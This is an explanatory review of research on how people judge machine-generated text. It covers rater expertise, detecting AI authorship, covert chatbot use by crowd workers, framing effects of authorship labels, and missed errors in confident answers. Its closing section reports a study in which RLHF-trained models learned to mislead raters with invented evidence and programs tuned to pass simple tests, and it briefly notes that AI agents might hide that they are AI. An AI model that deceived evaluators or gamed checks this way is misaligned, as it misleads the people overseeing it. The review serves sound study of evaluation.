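The teachers were trained to assess writing and had rated both sets of stories, while each crowd worker had seen only one set. To separate these two advantages, Karpinska and colleagues showed new crowd workers the human story and GPT-2's story for the same prompt together. These workers rated the human stories higher by 0.44 points for coherence, 0.79 for relevance and 0.49 for likability, between 60% and 70% of the gap in the teachers' ratings. Much of the teachers' apparent expertise may therefore have come from having seen both kinds of story.

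The paper also exaggerates how much harsher the teachers were than the crowd workers. It compares the teachers' coherence score for GPT-2's stories, 3.73, with a crowd score of 4.11, which is actually the crowd's score for human stories on the first day. The crowd gave GPT-2's stories 3.82, so the two groups nearly agreed about them. They disagreed more about the human stories, which the teachers rated as more coherent than the crowd did.

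The teachers didn't agree much with one another either. Krippendorff's alpha for coherence was 0.14 for the human stories and 0.17 for GPT-2's, no higher than among crowd workers on their better days, and for likability it was about zero. The teachers reached fair agreement only on the relevance of GPT-2's stories, at 0.54, probably because many of those stories strayed far from the prompt. Three teachers were enough to show which set of stories was better, but not to score any one story reliably.

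Two of the teachers later met to discuss 60 of their worst disagreements. They first rescored the stories, and in about a fifth of cases one of them decided their own earlier score was a mistake. Better instructions could prevent some of the other disagreements, such as whether slang counts as bad grammar. The teachers eventually agreed on 80% of the stories, and still disagreed on the rest because they differed in how strict they were.

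The teachers said they needed to rate 10 to 20 stories before they settled on a standard, but most crowd workers rate only one or two. The teachers also spent longer on GPT-2's stories than on human ones, an average of 87 seconds compared with 70, because they were trying to work out what the author of a strange passage had meant. Crowd workers spent less time on GPT-2's stories than on human ones.

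Teachers were not much more expensive. Rating 200 stories cost $144 on Mechanical Turk, $187.50 with these teachers and $262.50 with three others the researchers hired on Upwork. The first three teachers came from the researchers' own circle, so it matters that the Upwork teachers also preferred the human-written stories on everything except grammar.

Crowd workers may still be good enough for judging some qualities of a text. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites work that recommends experts for judging whether a text is useful or repetitive, and accepts crowd workers for other qualities if researchers interpret the results carefully.

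### Untrained readers guess the author

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked crowd workers whether a person or a machine had written a text. Each of 780 workers read five passages of a little over 100 words, all of one type: stories, local news or recipes. People had written some of the passages, and either GPT-2 or the much larger GPT-3 had written the others. Workers chose from four answers, ranging from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated".

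Workers correctly judged whether a text was written by a human or a machine 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time with GPT-3, which is no better than chance. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%. With GPT-3, workers called about 65% of the texts human, although only half were. They answered "definitely" about half the time, roughly as often as with GPT-2, so they didn't notice that the task had become harder. Agreement between workers was close to zero.

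Some workers took formality, clarity and spelling mistakes as signs of a human author, while others took the same features as signs of a machine. One thought a computer "would know better" than to leave out an Oxford comma, while another was sure that "no bot" could manage proper grammar and punctuation. GPT-3 wrote about a pirate who would rather be at home with his wife and son, and a reader decided that no machine could understand such a wish. Another reasoned that a text with a quotation must have a human author because AI can't interview people, but a language model can make up a quotation.

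Clark and colleagues sorted 150 of the raters' explanations for their judgements. Nearly half of the reasons concerned form, such as grammar and style, which GPT-3 imitated well. Only a quarter concerned the text's content, where GPT-3 was more likely to make mistakes.

The researchers then tried three short kinds of training on 1,170 new workers, using GPT-3's texts:

- Written advice told workers to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar or style. Accuracy was 52%.
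- Three practice texts, each followed by the answer and an explanation, raised it to 55%.
- Three practice pairs, each with one human and one machine text, gave 53%.

Only the practice texts made a statistically significant difference, and only when stories, news and recipes were pooled. They also led workers to pay more attention to content, which half of their reasons now concerned. That was a better place to look, but workers were still wrong almost half the time. Either three examples are too few to teach the skill, or 100 words of GPT-3 text often contain no sign that a machine wrote them.

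### Readers who write with language models

Some people can identify machine text very well. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to read non-fiction articles of up to about 1,000 words. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times*, and a language model had written the other half from the same headlines. Four of the nine didn't use language models for writing, though one used them daily for other things. These four identified 57% of the machine-written articles but also mistook about 52% of the human ones for machine text, which is close to guessing. The other five, who often used language models to write or edit, identified 93% of the machine-written articles and mistook only 3% of the human ones.

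Those five then read four more batches, for a total of 300 articles. The later articles came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from OpenAI's GPT-4o with every sentence paraphrased, and from OpenAI's o1-pro, first with ordinary instructions and then with instructions to avoid the signs the readers had said they looked for. The majority vote of the five was wrong about one of the 300 articles.

Individually, the five readers were right about 91% of the time. Five independent readers with that accuracy would be right about 99% of the time by majority vote, so the near-perfect score reflects the combined vote more than any one reader's accuracy. One of the five took slang and contractions as signs of a human author. That reader identified only 5 of o1-pro's first 30 articles as machine-generated, and none of the 30 written to avoid detection, but the other four outvoted that reader.

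The readers had to explain every decision in a paragraph. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of explanations, sentence structure in 36%, and grammar, originality and quotations in just under a quarter each. They knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and they noticed lists of three things and experts who all sounded alike. They noticed that human reporters keep writing "says", while models tend to write "notes" or "explains". Only one reader used characters' names as a clue, although an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles. The four inexperienced readers took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of a machine, and expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than machines, although people make more.

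The researchers chose these readers partly by testing them, which suggests that frequent use alone doesn't make someone a good detector, despite the paper's title. One of the first five recruits did extremely well, so the researchers tried out ten more people who edited or wrote professionally and used language models often. Candidates had to get four out of five difficult articles right and then at least 54 of the 60 in the first batch. Only four of the ten passed both tests. The 93% on the first batch is therefore partly a result of choosing people who had done well on it. The later batches are a fairer test. They show that very reliable readers exist and that a test can find them, but not how common such readers are among people who use ChatGPT.

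A larger experiment found no detectable link between how often people used AI and how accurately they recognised its writing. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. But the researchers asked about AI use of any kind, and writing or editing with a model may teach people more about its style than asking it for facts does.

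Participants who were told after each pair whether they had been right averaged 65.1% accuracy, compared with 55.4% for those who got no feedback. Without feedback, people were least accurate when they were most confident, scoring below 50%. Some were consistently wrong, probably because they stuck to a false rule that feedback would have corrected.

### Recent results on agreement and accuracy

The results from 2026 again depend on who is reading. *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) reports that one informed reader correctly identified whether a human or Claude had written the introduction to a research paper in 108 of 120 cases. But *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, lists 60 trainee teachers who scored 49.9% on student essays and experienced maxillofacial specialists who scored 54% on manuscripts in their own field. Knowing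 a subject well apparently isn't enough to recognise machine-generated text about it.

Agrahari, Kumar and Singh (2026), in *TRIDENT and SHAKTI*, asked four native Hindi speakers to judge 800 texts. Two had worked on language technology and two were specialists in Hindi linguistics. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.54 on whether a person or a machine had written a text, far above the near-zero figure for Clark's crowd workers. It was 0.72 for fluency and 0.46 for coherence.

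The same paper gives a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67 for authorship. The two coefficients should be almost identical when all four raters choose between two answers for every text, so at least one figure is probably wrong unless some ratings were missing. Neither figure measures how often the readers were right, since they could agree on a wrong answer.

Accuracy can mislead too, if readers lean towards one answer. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers correctly identified 67% of human posts but only 43% of posts that a language model had altered. The paper concludes that readers don't notice the alteration. When "don't know" answers are left out, however, readers suspected AI in 50% of the altered posts and only 25% of the human ones. They could tell the difference to some extent, but usually assumed that a person had written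 the post.

### When a wrong guess about the author matters

Identifying a text's author and judging its quality are separate tasks. The teachers in Karpinska's study did not know that a machine had written the second set of stories, yet they still rated it lower. A reader may also recognise a machine's article by the name Emily and still think it well written.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which readers correctly judged whether a poem was by a human or an AI only 46.6% of the time, but rated the AI's poems higher for rhythm and beauty. If accuracy is reliably below 50%, readers must be noticing a difference but misjudging which poems are the AI's. They may have preferred the AI's poems and assumed that the better poems were human. Their mistake about authorship doesn't imply that they were wrong about which poems they enjoyed.

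If a reader mistakes machine text for human text because they missed a serious fault, that casts doubt on their quality rating too. One of Clark's workers noticed a recipe that said to bake something in the oven "on top of the stove". A worker who thought a person wrote that recipe because the punctuation was correct would probably also have called it coherent. The workers' accuracy of 49.9% doesn't by itself show that they read this carelessly, since the human and machine texts might have been equally good. Their explanations for their guesses are better evidence, because many were about grammar and style and few were about meaning.

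Judgements of a text's quality and of who wrote it can also depend on the same impression. Milička and colleagues asked participants which passage was easier to read before asking which was human. Without feedback, the odds of correctly identifying the human passage were almost eight times higher when participants had found it easier to read. People seem to have assumed that the easier text was the human one. If so, their guesses about authorship were partly judgements of quality, and reporting both results as separate evidence would count the same impression twice.

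A more direct way to check quality ratings is to damage some texts, for example by swapping the order of events, and see whether their scores fall. If the scores don't fall, the raters aren't judging coherence, whatever they believe about the author.

### Is the crowd worker judging unaided?

Karpinska's and Clark's crowd workers did their tasks before ChatGPT existed. A worker today can give the task to a chatbot, and the researcher may then be collecting the chatbot's ratings instead of a person's.

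In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) checked whether crowd workers used language models to answer a short survey about drones and privacy, which ran in July and August 2025. They recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted. They suspected AI use by anyone who copied a question and pasted in a longish text from elsewhere, who pasted at least once for every open question, or who admitted using AI. By this standard, 8% of 50 people on Prolific, a site designed for academic research, had used a language model, compared with 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk.

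The difference is too large to be chance, but neither figure is precise. The 8% on Prolific is only four people, so the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, so one organised group may have inflated the result. Xu and Malkin also could not confirm their suspicions or tell a person who wanted help with grammar from one who never read the question.

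Other estimates vary widely. Xu and Malkin cite an earlier one that put AI use on Mechanical Turk at 33% to 46% in a text-summarising task. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a survey in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used language models for open-ended questions. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 6% of Prolific respondents said they used AI to produce answers or choose options, and 73% said they didn't use it at all. Self-reports probably understate AI use, because none of Xu and Malkin's 150 Prolific participants admitted to it, not even those whose pasting showed they had used AI.

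None of these figures measures what happens when people rate texts. Xu and Malkin's main evidence was pasted prose, but a rater who picks the happier of two stories only clicks a button. Someone who showed both stories to a chatbot and clicked its choice might leave no trace except a switch to another browser tab. Frequent tab switching identified suspected chatbot users with 80% accuracy, but suspecting nobody would have been 77% accurate, because only 46 of the 199 participants were suspects.

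Measuring agreement between raters won't reveal which crowd workers rely on a language model, and may make those workers look unusually careful. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models agreed with human coders more closely than crowd workers did.

The usual checks also have limits:

- **Speed.** Suspected users took longer than other participants, with a median of about ten minutes against six, so removing people who finish too fast would miss most of them.
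- **A request not to use AI.** Xu and Malkin suspected none of the 50 Prolific participants who received one. Without the request they had suspected only four of 50, so the difference could easily be chance.
- **Blocking copy and paste.** On Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% may still have used a model, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. About 14% sent no keystroke data, possibly because they had disabled the recording.
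- **Simple open questions.** Asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of suspected users answered "sphere" or "spherical", while most other people said "round" or "a circle". But plenty of people know the word "sphere", and a user can ask the model for a casual answer.
- **AI-text detectors.** *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) warns that their scores are probabilities and can't replace a person's judgement. They also need written answers to work on.

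Looking at all of a respondent's answers together may detect AI use better than judging each one alone. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) finds that AI use shows up in patterns of behaviour across a whole survey. Someone who rates only five short texts may leave too little behaviour to analyse.

An AI agent that operates a web browser can complete a survey without human help. Xu and Malkin found no such agents among their participants in mid-2025, before the agents were widely available. When they then gave the survey to agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity, the agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to take part. This may not hold for agents instructed to hide that they are AI.

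*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a March 2026 test by Çelebi and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video attention check, compared with 17% of 240 attempts by AI agents. Almost no Prolific respondents had the kind of internet address that agents typically use. Fully automated respondents were therefore probably rare on Prolific at that time. However, some agents passed the check, and newer ones may well do better with video. The check also can't stop a real person from watching the video and then asking a chatbot which story is better.

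## Authorship labels and the wording of questions

People tend to rate a story lower if they believe a machine wrote it, even when every word is the same. This is a framing effect, a change in judgement caused by wording, labels or presentation while the text stays the same. Page layout and the wording of the question could have similar effects, but there is less evidence for them.

### Short stories with true and false labels

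Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested authorship labels on fiction in *Bot or not*, a 2026 paper in *Judgment and Decision Making* that describes three experiments. The first had 1,682 adult participants, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, up from 1,498 in an earlier preprint. Each participant read one of six short stories, three by humans and three that ChatGPT had written on similar themes. The researchers told half the participants that a human had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had, so many labels were false. Participants then rated the story's quality and how absorbing it was.

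Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's stories scored 6% higher than human-written ones for quality and 8% higher for engagement, and gained a further 3% when readers thought a human had written them. The text therefore affected scores two to three times as much as the label. Human-written stories also scored higher when participants believed a human had written them. ChatGPT's stories with a false human label received the highest ratings, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

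The table uses these percentages to estimate roughly how the four combinations compare on quality. The baseline of 100 is the rating of a human story that readers thought was ChatGPT's. The other figures assume that a human label adds 3% to the rating of either kind of story.

| Who wrote the story | Readers told "a human" | Readers told "ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 109 | 106 |
| A human | 103 | 100 |

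The evidence is stronger for the label effect than for the text effect. About 840 people were randomly assigned to each label, so the two groups should have differed in little else. But there were only three stories by each kind of author, so one dull story could shift the text effect, however many people took part.

An earlier experiment suggests that the choice of stories matters. In the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), ChatGPT's stories were nearly as good as human ones rather than better. An AI label again lowered ratings, whether or not the label was true.

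The size of the label effect also depends on the readers. In the Villanova experiment, people with a more favourable view of AI gave higher ratings to stories with an AI label. An average penalty of 3% could therefore mean that some readers applied a large penalty and others applied none. Similarly, the misinformation warning on GPT-2's news stories affected Democrats and Republicans differently.

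In the other two experiments, 905 people read a pair of stories on the same theme, one by a human and one by ChatGPT, and tried to pick the human one. They were right about 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. The 39% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, although Sears and Weisberg summarise the results as no better than chance. If about 450 people took part in each experiment, the margin of error is about five points. As in the poetry experiment (46.6% accuracy), readers may have assumed that the text they liked better was the human one. People who said they knew a lot about AI did somewhat better, but those who claimed expertise in literature did no better than others.

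### ChatGPT's poems and famous poets

Porter and Machery found the same two effects for poetry in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). They used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 to imitate ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky, and did not select the best results. In one experiment, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. The researchers told one group that the poems were by humans, another that they were by AI, and a third nothing about who wrote them.

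Participants who thought the poems were by AI rated them lower on 13 of the 14 qualities than participants who thought humans had written them, regardless of the real author. Participants who knew nothing about the author preferred ChatGPT's poems to the human poets' poems.

Porter and Machery suggest that ChatGPT's poems were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for machine-made nonsense. Smithsonian Magazine reports that one participant wrote, in capitals, that a T. S. Eliot poem made no sense and could not have come "from someone that has feelings". The preference may therefore reflect what people enjoy on a quick first read. Someone who had studied Eliot might well rate the same poems differently.

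In both studies, general readers preferred ChatGPT's writing, judged texts more favourably when told a human had written them, and could not reliably tell which texts were human. The poetry study dates from 2024 and used a model that was already old then, so it can't show how readers would rate poems by the leading models of late 2026. Porter and Machery also cite earlier experiments in which readers rated AI poems lower than human ones, whether or not they knew who had written them. Preferences between human and AI texts have thus varied with the models and the texts, but readers judged texts less favourably when they were labelled as AI-written in all three experiments that used false labels.

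PsyPost describes further support from 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, in which people consistently valued creative writing less when they were told it came from AI. The experiments tested whether anything could soften this reaction. Five of them varied the writing itself, using poems and short stories by ChatGPT that participants rated for quality, creativity and enjoyment.

### Separating the text from the label

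If an evaluation uses only true labels, every AI text has an AI label and every human text has a human label. Any difference in ratings could then come from either the text or the label. A crossed design avoids this problem by pairing each kind of text with both labels, which gives four average ratings:

| | Told "human" | Told "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| AI text | a | b |
| Human text | c | d |

Comparing a with c, or b with d, changes the text while the label stays the same. Comparing a with b, or c with d, changes only the label. Averaging each pair of differences gives the two effects:

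text effect = ((a − c) + (b − d)) / 2

label effect = ((a − b) + (c − d)) / 2

With the estimates for the Villanova stories, the text effect is ((109 − 103) + (106 − 100)) / 2 = 6 in ChatGPT's favour, and the label effect is ((109 − 106) + (103 − 100)) / 2 = 3 in favour of the human label. An evaluation with only true labels would compare b with c, which is 106 against 103. That difference always equals the text effect minus the label effect, so here ChatGPT's measured advantage would be 3 points instead of 6. If the label effect were larger than the text effect, the text that readers liked better would get the lower score.

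Comparing a − b with c − d, using the same four averages, also shows whether an AI label lowers the scores of AI texts more than those of human texts. An experiment that varies the labels only on AI texts, as the five with ChatGPT's poems and stories appear to have done, measures a − b but can't show whether the label would lower the scores of human writing equally.

*Man vs. machine*, an experiment in several countries, applied the crossed design to research blogs. Readers rated each blog from 0 to 4 on ten attributes of a good blog, and the researchers estimated the effects of the actual author and the reported author separately. They also calculated a score from only the nine attributes that readers said were important, which is a sensible check because a label might change ratings of something that readers don't much care about.

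Even a crossed design can't show whether an AI label lowers ratings or a human label raises them. That requires a group that sees no label, like the one in Porter and Machery's experiment. If that group's ratings match those of people told that a human wrote the text, the AI label is responsible for the difference.

The wording of the label matters too. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which people read identical metaphors attributed to either a "famous 20th-century poet" or a computer program. People found the metaphors credited to the poet more meaningful, understood them faster and interpreted them more richly. But the poet label suggests fame and talent as well as a human author, so metaphors credited to an unknown amateur might have had much less of an advantage over the program's.

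A crossed design requires researchers to mislead some readers with a false label, which not everyone will believe. Disbelief makes the label's measured effect smaller. Researchers can ask afterwards who believed the label, but removing the sceptics could mean the groups are no longer comparable, because the people who doubt a human label on an AI text may be the most attentive readers. It is safer to report the result for everyone and give the share of doubters separately.

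Sears and Weisberg also showed each person only one story and one label. Someone who sees a "human" story followed by an "AI" story can easily guess what the experiment is about, and may try to seem fair or give the expected answer. But readers who see only one story have nothing to compare it with, and having a comparison mattered a great deal when Karpinska and colleagues showed crowd workers human and machine stories side by side.

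### The same excerpts in three layouts

A page's layout can suggest who wrote a text even when no author is named. For *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), Huschens, Briesch and colleagues recruited 606 people through Prolific and showed them short encyclopedia texts on the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate. Each participant saw all the texts in one layout: a ChatGPT window, a Wikipedia page or plain text.

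Each topic had an introduction from Wikipedia and a version of about the same length by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Each participant read two Wikipedia texts and two ChatGPT texts. Because both kinds of text appeared in every layout, the researchers could separate the effect of the layout from the effect of the writing. Participants rated how well 11 adjectives, such as "accurate", "honest" and "clear", described each text, from 1 (very poorly) to 5 (very well). The researchers grouped the ratings into four qualities.

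| Median rating (1 to 5) | ChatGPT layout | Plain text | Wikipedia layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 4.25 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Trustworthiness | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Clarity | 4.50 | 4.42 | 4.42 |
| Engagement | 3.88 | 3.75 | 3.88 |

None of the differences between layouts was statistically significant. Layout also had no clear effect on how long people spent reading or how many comprehension questions they got wrong.

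This null result matters because evaluations use different interfaces. If a chat window changed people's trust in a text, researchers could not compare credibility ratings collected there with those from a plain survey page. The result is also evidence against the idea that any association with AI lowers people's ratings of a text.

With about 200 people per layout and a typical spread of 0.5 points, the difference in competence ratings between two layouts has a margin of error of about 0.1 points. A large effect would have been obvious, but an effect of 3%, like that of the label in the Villanova experiment, would be about 0.13 points here and only just detectable.

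Huschens and colleagues conclude that people trust ChatGPT's texts even when they know the source. The experiment doesn't support this, because nobody told the participants who wrote the texts. Half of the texts in the ChatGPT layout came from Wikipedia, and the paper reports no check that participants noticed the layout or took it as a sign of authorship. They may have regarded it as decoration, and a layout is much easier to overlook than a sentence naming the author.

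Readers also had little reason to doubt the texts, which covered uncontroversial subjects and in which the researchers had found no major errors. Most ratings were already near the top of the scale. A ChatGPT layout might have more effect on ratings of medical advice or a disputed political claim.

The writing itself did affect some ratings. Participants found ChatGPT's texts clearer than Wikipedia's (medians of 4.50 and 4.33) and slightly more engaging. They rated the two about equally for competence and trustworthiness, which seems reasonable because the texts were about equally accurate.

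### Neutral and leading questions

Schoch, Yang and Ji argue in *"This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?"* (2020) that researchers who evaluate generated text have largely overlooked the effects of question wording. Papers often omit the exact question that raters answered, so readers can't judge whether it encouraged a particular answer. The paper is an opinion paper and doesn't measure the size of these effects.

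An invented example shows how a question can produce a misleading result. Suppose a base model wrote continuation A and a fine-tuned model wrote continuation B. A neutral question would be:

*Which continuation is happier: A, B, or neither?*

A leading version would be:

*How much happier is continuation B, from our improved model: slightly, clearly or much happier?*

Suppose that, of 100 raters, 40 think B is happier, 30 think A is, and 30 see no difference. Answers to the neutral question would show a modest lead for B. The leading question offers no accurate answer for the other 60 raters, who must choose "slightly" or leave it blank. If they all choose "slightly", the researchers can report that every rater found the fine-tuned model's text happier, although most did not. The words "our improved model" might also influence some of the 40 by revealing which result the researchers want.

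A loaded question can still allow a fair comparison between two models if it affects both equally. "How vivid is this text?" suggests that the text is at least somewhat vivid, which may make both models' scores too high but leave the difference between them about right. A question is more harmful when it favours one side, for instance by naming the newer model or always describing the same text first.

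Even fair questions can give different results when they ask about opposite qualities, such as how clear or how confusing a text is. Huschens and colleagues measured clarity with the adjectives "clear", "understandable" and "confusing", and reversed the scores for "confusing". They calculated how closely the answers for each adjective matched the quality that all three were supposed to measure, with 1 as a perfect match. The figures were 0.86 for "clear" and 0.83 for "understandable", but only 0.54 for "confusing". Some raters may have missed the change of direction, and others may have thought a text could be clear in general but confusing in one place.

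Including both positive and negative adjectives still helps to identify careless raters, because someone who gives every adjective a 5 without reading will rate the same text as both very clear and very confusing.

A question can be neutral and still tell raters exactly what to judge. OpenAI's raters in the GPT-2 style experiment had to treat offensive text as strongly negative, which certainly changed their choices. The rule was still neutral because it defined the quality they were judging and applied equally to every model. If researchers publish such a definition, readers who disagree with it can take that into account. Schoch and colleagues therefore recommend that papers include a "human evaluation statement" with the question wording and other design details that could affect the results.

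Researchers can also measure the effect of wording by randomly splitting the raters into two halves, which judge the same texts but answer differently worded versions of the question. If the two halves prefer different models, reporting only one result could mislead readers.

### Blind and informed rating

In a blind evaluation, raters don't know who or what wrote each text. *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* shows how much knowing this can affect ratings. Participants rated their empathy for personal stories by people and by ChatGPT. Some of ChatGPT's stories came from an existing collection, and it wrote others in response to the participant's own story.

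| Source of ChatGPT's story | Author | Empathy for human story | Empathy for ChatGPT's story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing collection | Hidden | 4.01 | 3.83 |
| Existing collection | Shown | 4.10 | 3.61 |
| Written for the participant | Hidden | 3.96 | 4.30 |
| Written for the participant | Shown | 3.93 | 4.02 |

Showing the author widened the human stories' lead over those from the collection from 0.18 to 0.49 points. It reduced the lead of ChatGPT's personalised stories from 0.34 to 0.09, which was no longer statistically significant. Most of the change came from lower ratings for ChatGPT's stories. Ratings for the human stories changed by less than 0.1 points.

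A blind evaluation is better for comparing the writing of two versions of a model, because a rater who knows which version is new may favour it for that reason. Telling raters that both texts are by AI would be truthful, but it would not help them choose between the two.

Readers often know that a text is AI-generated, because they are using a chatbot or because the publisher has disclosed it. If knowing this reduces their enjoyment, blind ratings will overestimate how much they enjoy the text in practice. People who see no label also often assume that a human wrote the text, so an AI text may get some of the credit that a false human label would give it.

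Some argue that the author shouldn't matter. *Il Foglio* calls the idea that a story is worth more because of the life and work behind it an "aesthetic prejudice". Dorothea Lasky, whose poems were among those in Porter and Machery's study, told the *Washington Post* that if readers had a good experience with an AI poem, "I don't care who wrote it". This view is plausible for fiction and many poems, where readers don't expect the events to have happened to the author.

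Bias is a less plausible explanation for the lower ratings of stories in the empathy experiment. Someone might feel for a person describing a bereavement, then learn from the label that no such person exists. The label corrects a false belief on which that feeling depended, so the lower rating isn't necessarily biased. The same is true of a letter of condolence, which readers value partly as evidence that someone took the trouble to write it.

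Whether raters should see an authorship label depends on what the ratings are for. A publisher who plans to sell AI-written stories with a clear label needs ratings from people who have seen that label, preferably likely buyers. Those ratings may go out of date, because the label's effect depends on what people think of AI, which can change. Adding a second group that rated the stories without the label would show how much of a poor rating was due to the label, and so whether better writing could fix it.

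## Chatbot answers: length, confidence and correctness

Unlike a preference between poems, an answer to a factual question is usually either right or wrong. People may still prefer a wrong answer because it is longer, sounds more confident or agrees with what they already believe, and they may never learn that it was wrong unless they check it.

### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They had five chatbots summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. For most of the answers, they added a hidden instruction to write in one of four styles: cautious and uncertain, as if the model didn't know the subject; authoritative and persuasive; in simple words; or in technical language.

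Separate groups of crowd workers on Prolific gave the 1,500 answers an overall score from 1 to 5, rated how assertive and complex the answers were, or marked their errors. The researchers carefully checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true number of errors. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, leaving out answers in which the model refused to help.

| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers found an error | Researchers found an error |
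|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found errors 11 times as often as the crowd workers did in assertive answers, but less than twice as often in cautious ones. Whether an answer used simple or technical language made little difference to how many factual errors the crowd workers marked.

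The researchers' percentages are consistent with samples of only 48 to 60 answers per row, so chance could explain why they found more errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. The crowd workers' figures cover several times as many answers, so their drop from 7.1% to 2.2% is less likely to be due to chance. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which gave them fewer opportunities for mistakes.

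Part of the gap in every row comes from the scoring. About four people checked each answer, and the majority decided whether it contained an error, with a tie counting as half. If each person had a 20% chance of noticing an error, this rule would record only about 10% of the errors. The crowd workers also worked quickly, although they were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They received £0.60 for each pair of answers and typically earned over £13 an hour, which implies that they spent less than three minutes checking a pair for seven kinds of error.

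In an earlier round with 900 answers, refusals lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Answers written under the cautious instruction scored lowest, but the model refused in 24% of them, compared with 3.5% normally, and raters had good reason to dislike refusals.

Asking about each kind of error separately didn't fully solve the problem. To check that raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer that the model had written for a different request. Raters scored it lower than the answer beside it more than 97% of the time, so they were clearly reading. But they also marked more factual errors in these misplaced answers, even though the truth of a statement doesn't depend on the request. Once raters thought an answer was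 bad, they apparently expected to find other faults in it.

### Training a model on approval

If raters miss errors in confident answers, a model trained on their judgements could learn to convince them without becoming more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers.

In the question-answering task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, were given the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge the program and could run their own tests. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct judgements.

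The researchers fine-tuned two small models on existing solutions, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. They trained two versions of the question-answering model, one using a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other using a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots.

For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so the programming model never learned directly from human feedback. Instead, they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest of the benchmark's tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' judgements, almost as high as the 0.63 between two raters.

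| Change after training | Questions, judgements of arguments | Questions, Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that raters approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' judgements that were wrong | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Training made the models almost no better at either task. Raters used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540), so their extra mistakes didn't come from laziness. Between 71% and 90% of the raters made more mistakes with the trained model, rather than just a few gullible people.

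The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was often irrelevant, and some arguments began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the arguments were consistent and the invented evidence was more plausible. The programs also became harder to read after training, so raters relied more on tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but it often failed a rater's first test.

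### Why approval can rise while correctness does not

Raters approve some right answers and some wrong ones:

approval = c × t + (1 − c) × f

Here c is the share of answers that are correct, t is the share of correct answers that raters accept, and f is the share of wrong answers they accept. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and raters accept 70% of those and 40% of the wrong ones. Approval is then 55%. If the model learns to argue better and raters then accept 65% of the wrong answers, approval rises to 67.5%, even though still only half of the answers are correct.

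Training rewards chatbots for answers that people approve of, so it can make their answers longer, more confident or more correct. It may be very hard to train a small model to understand long passages better, but fairly easy to train it to stop contradicting itself.

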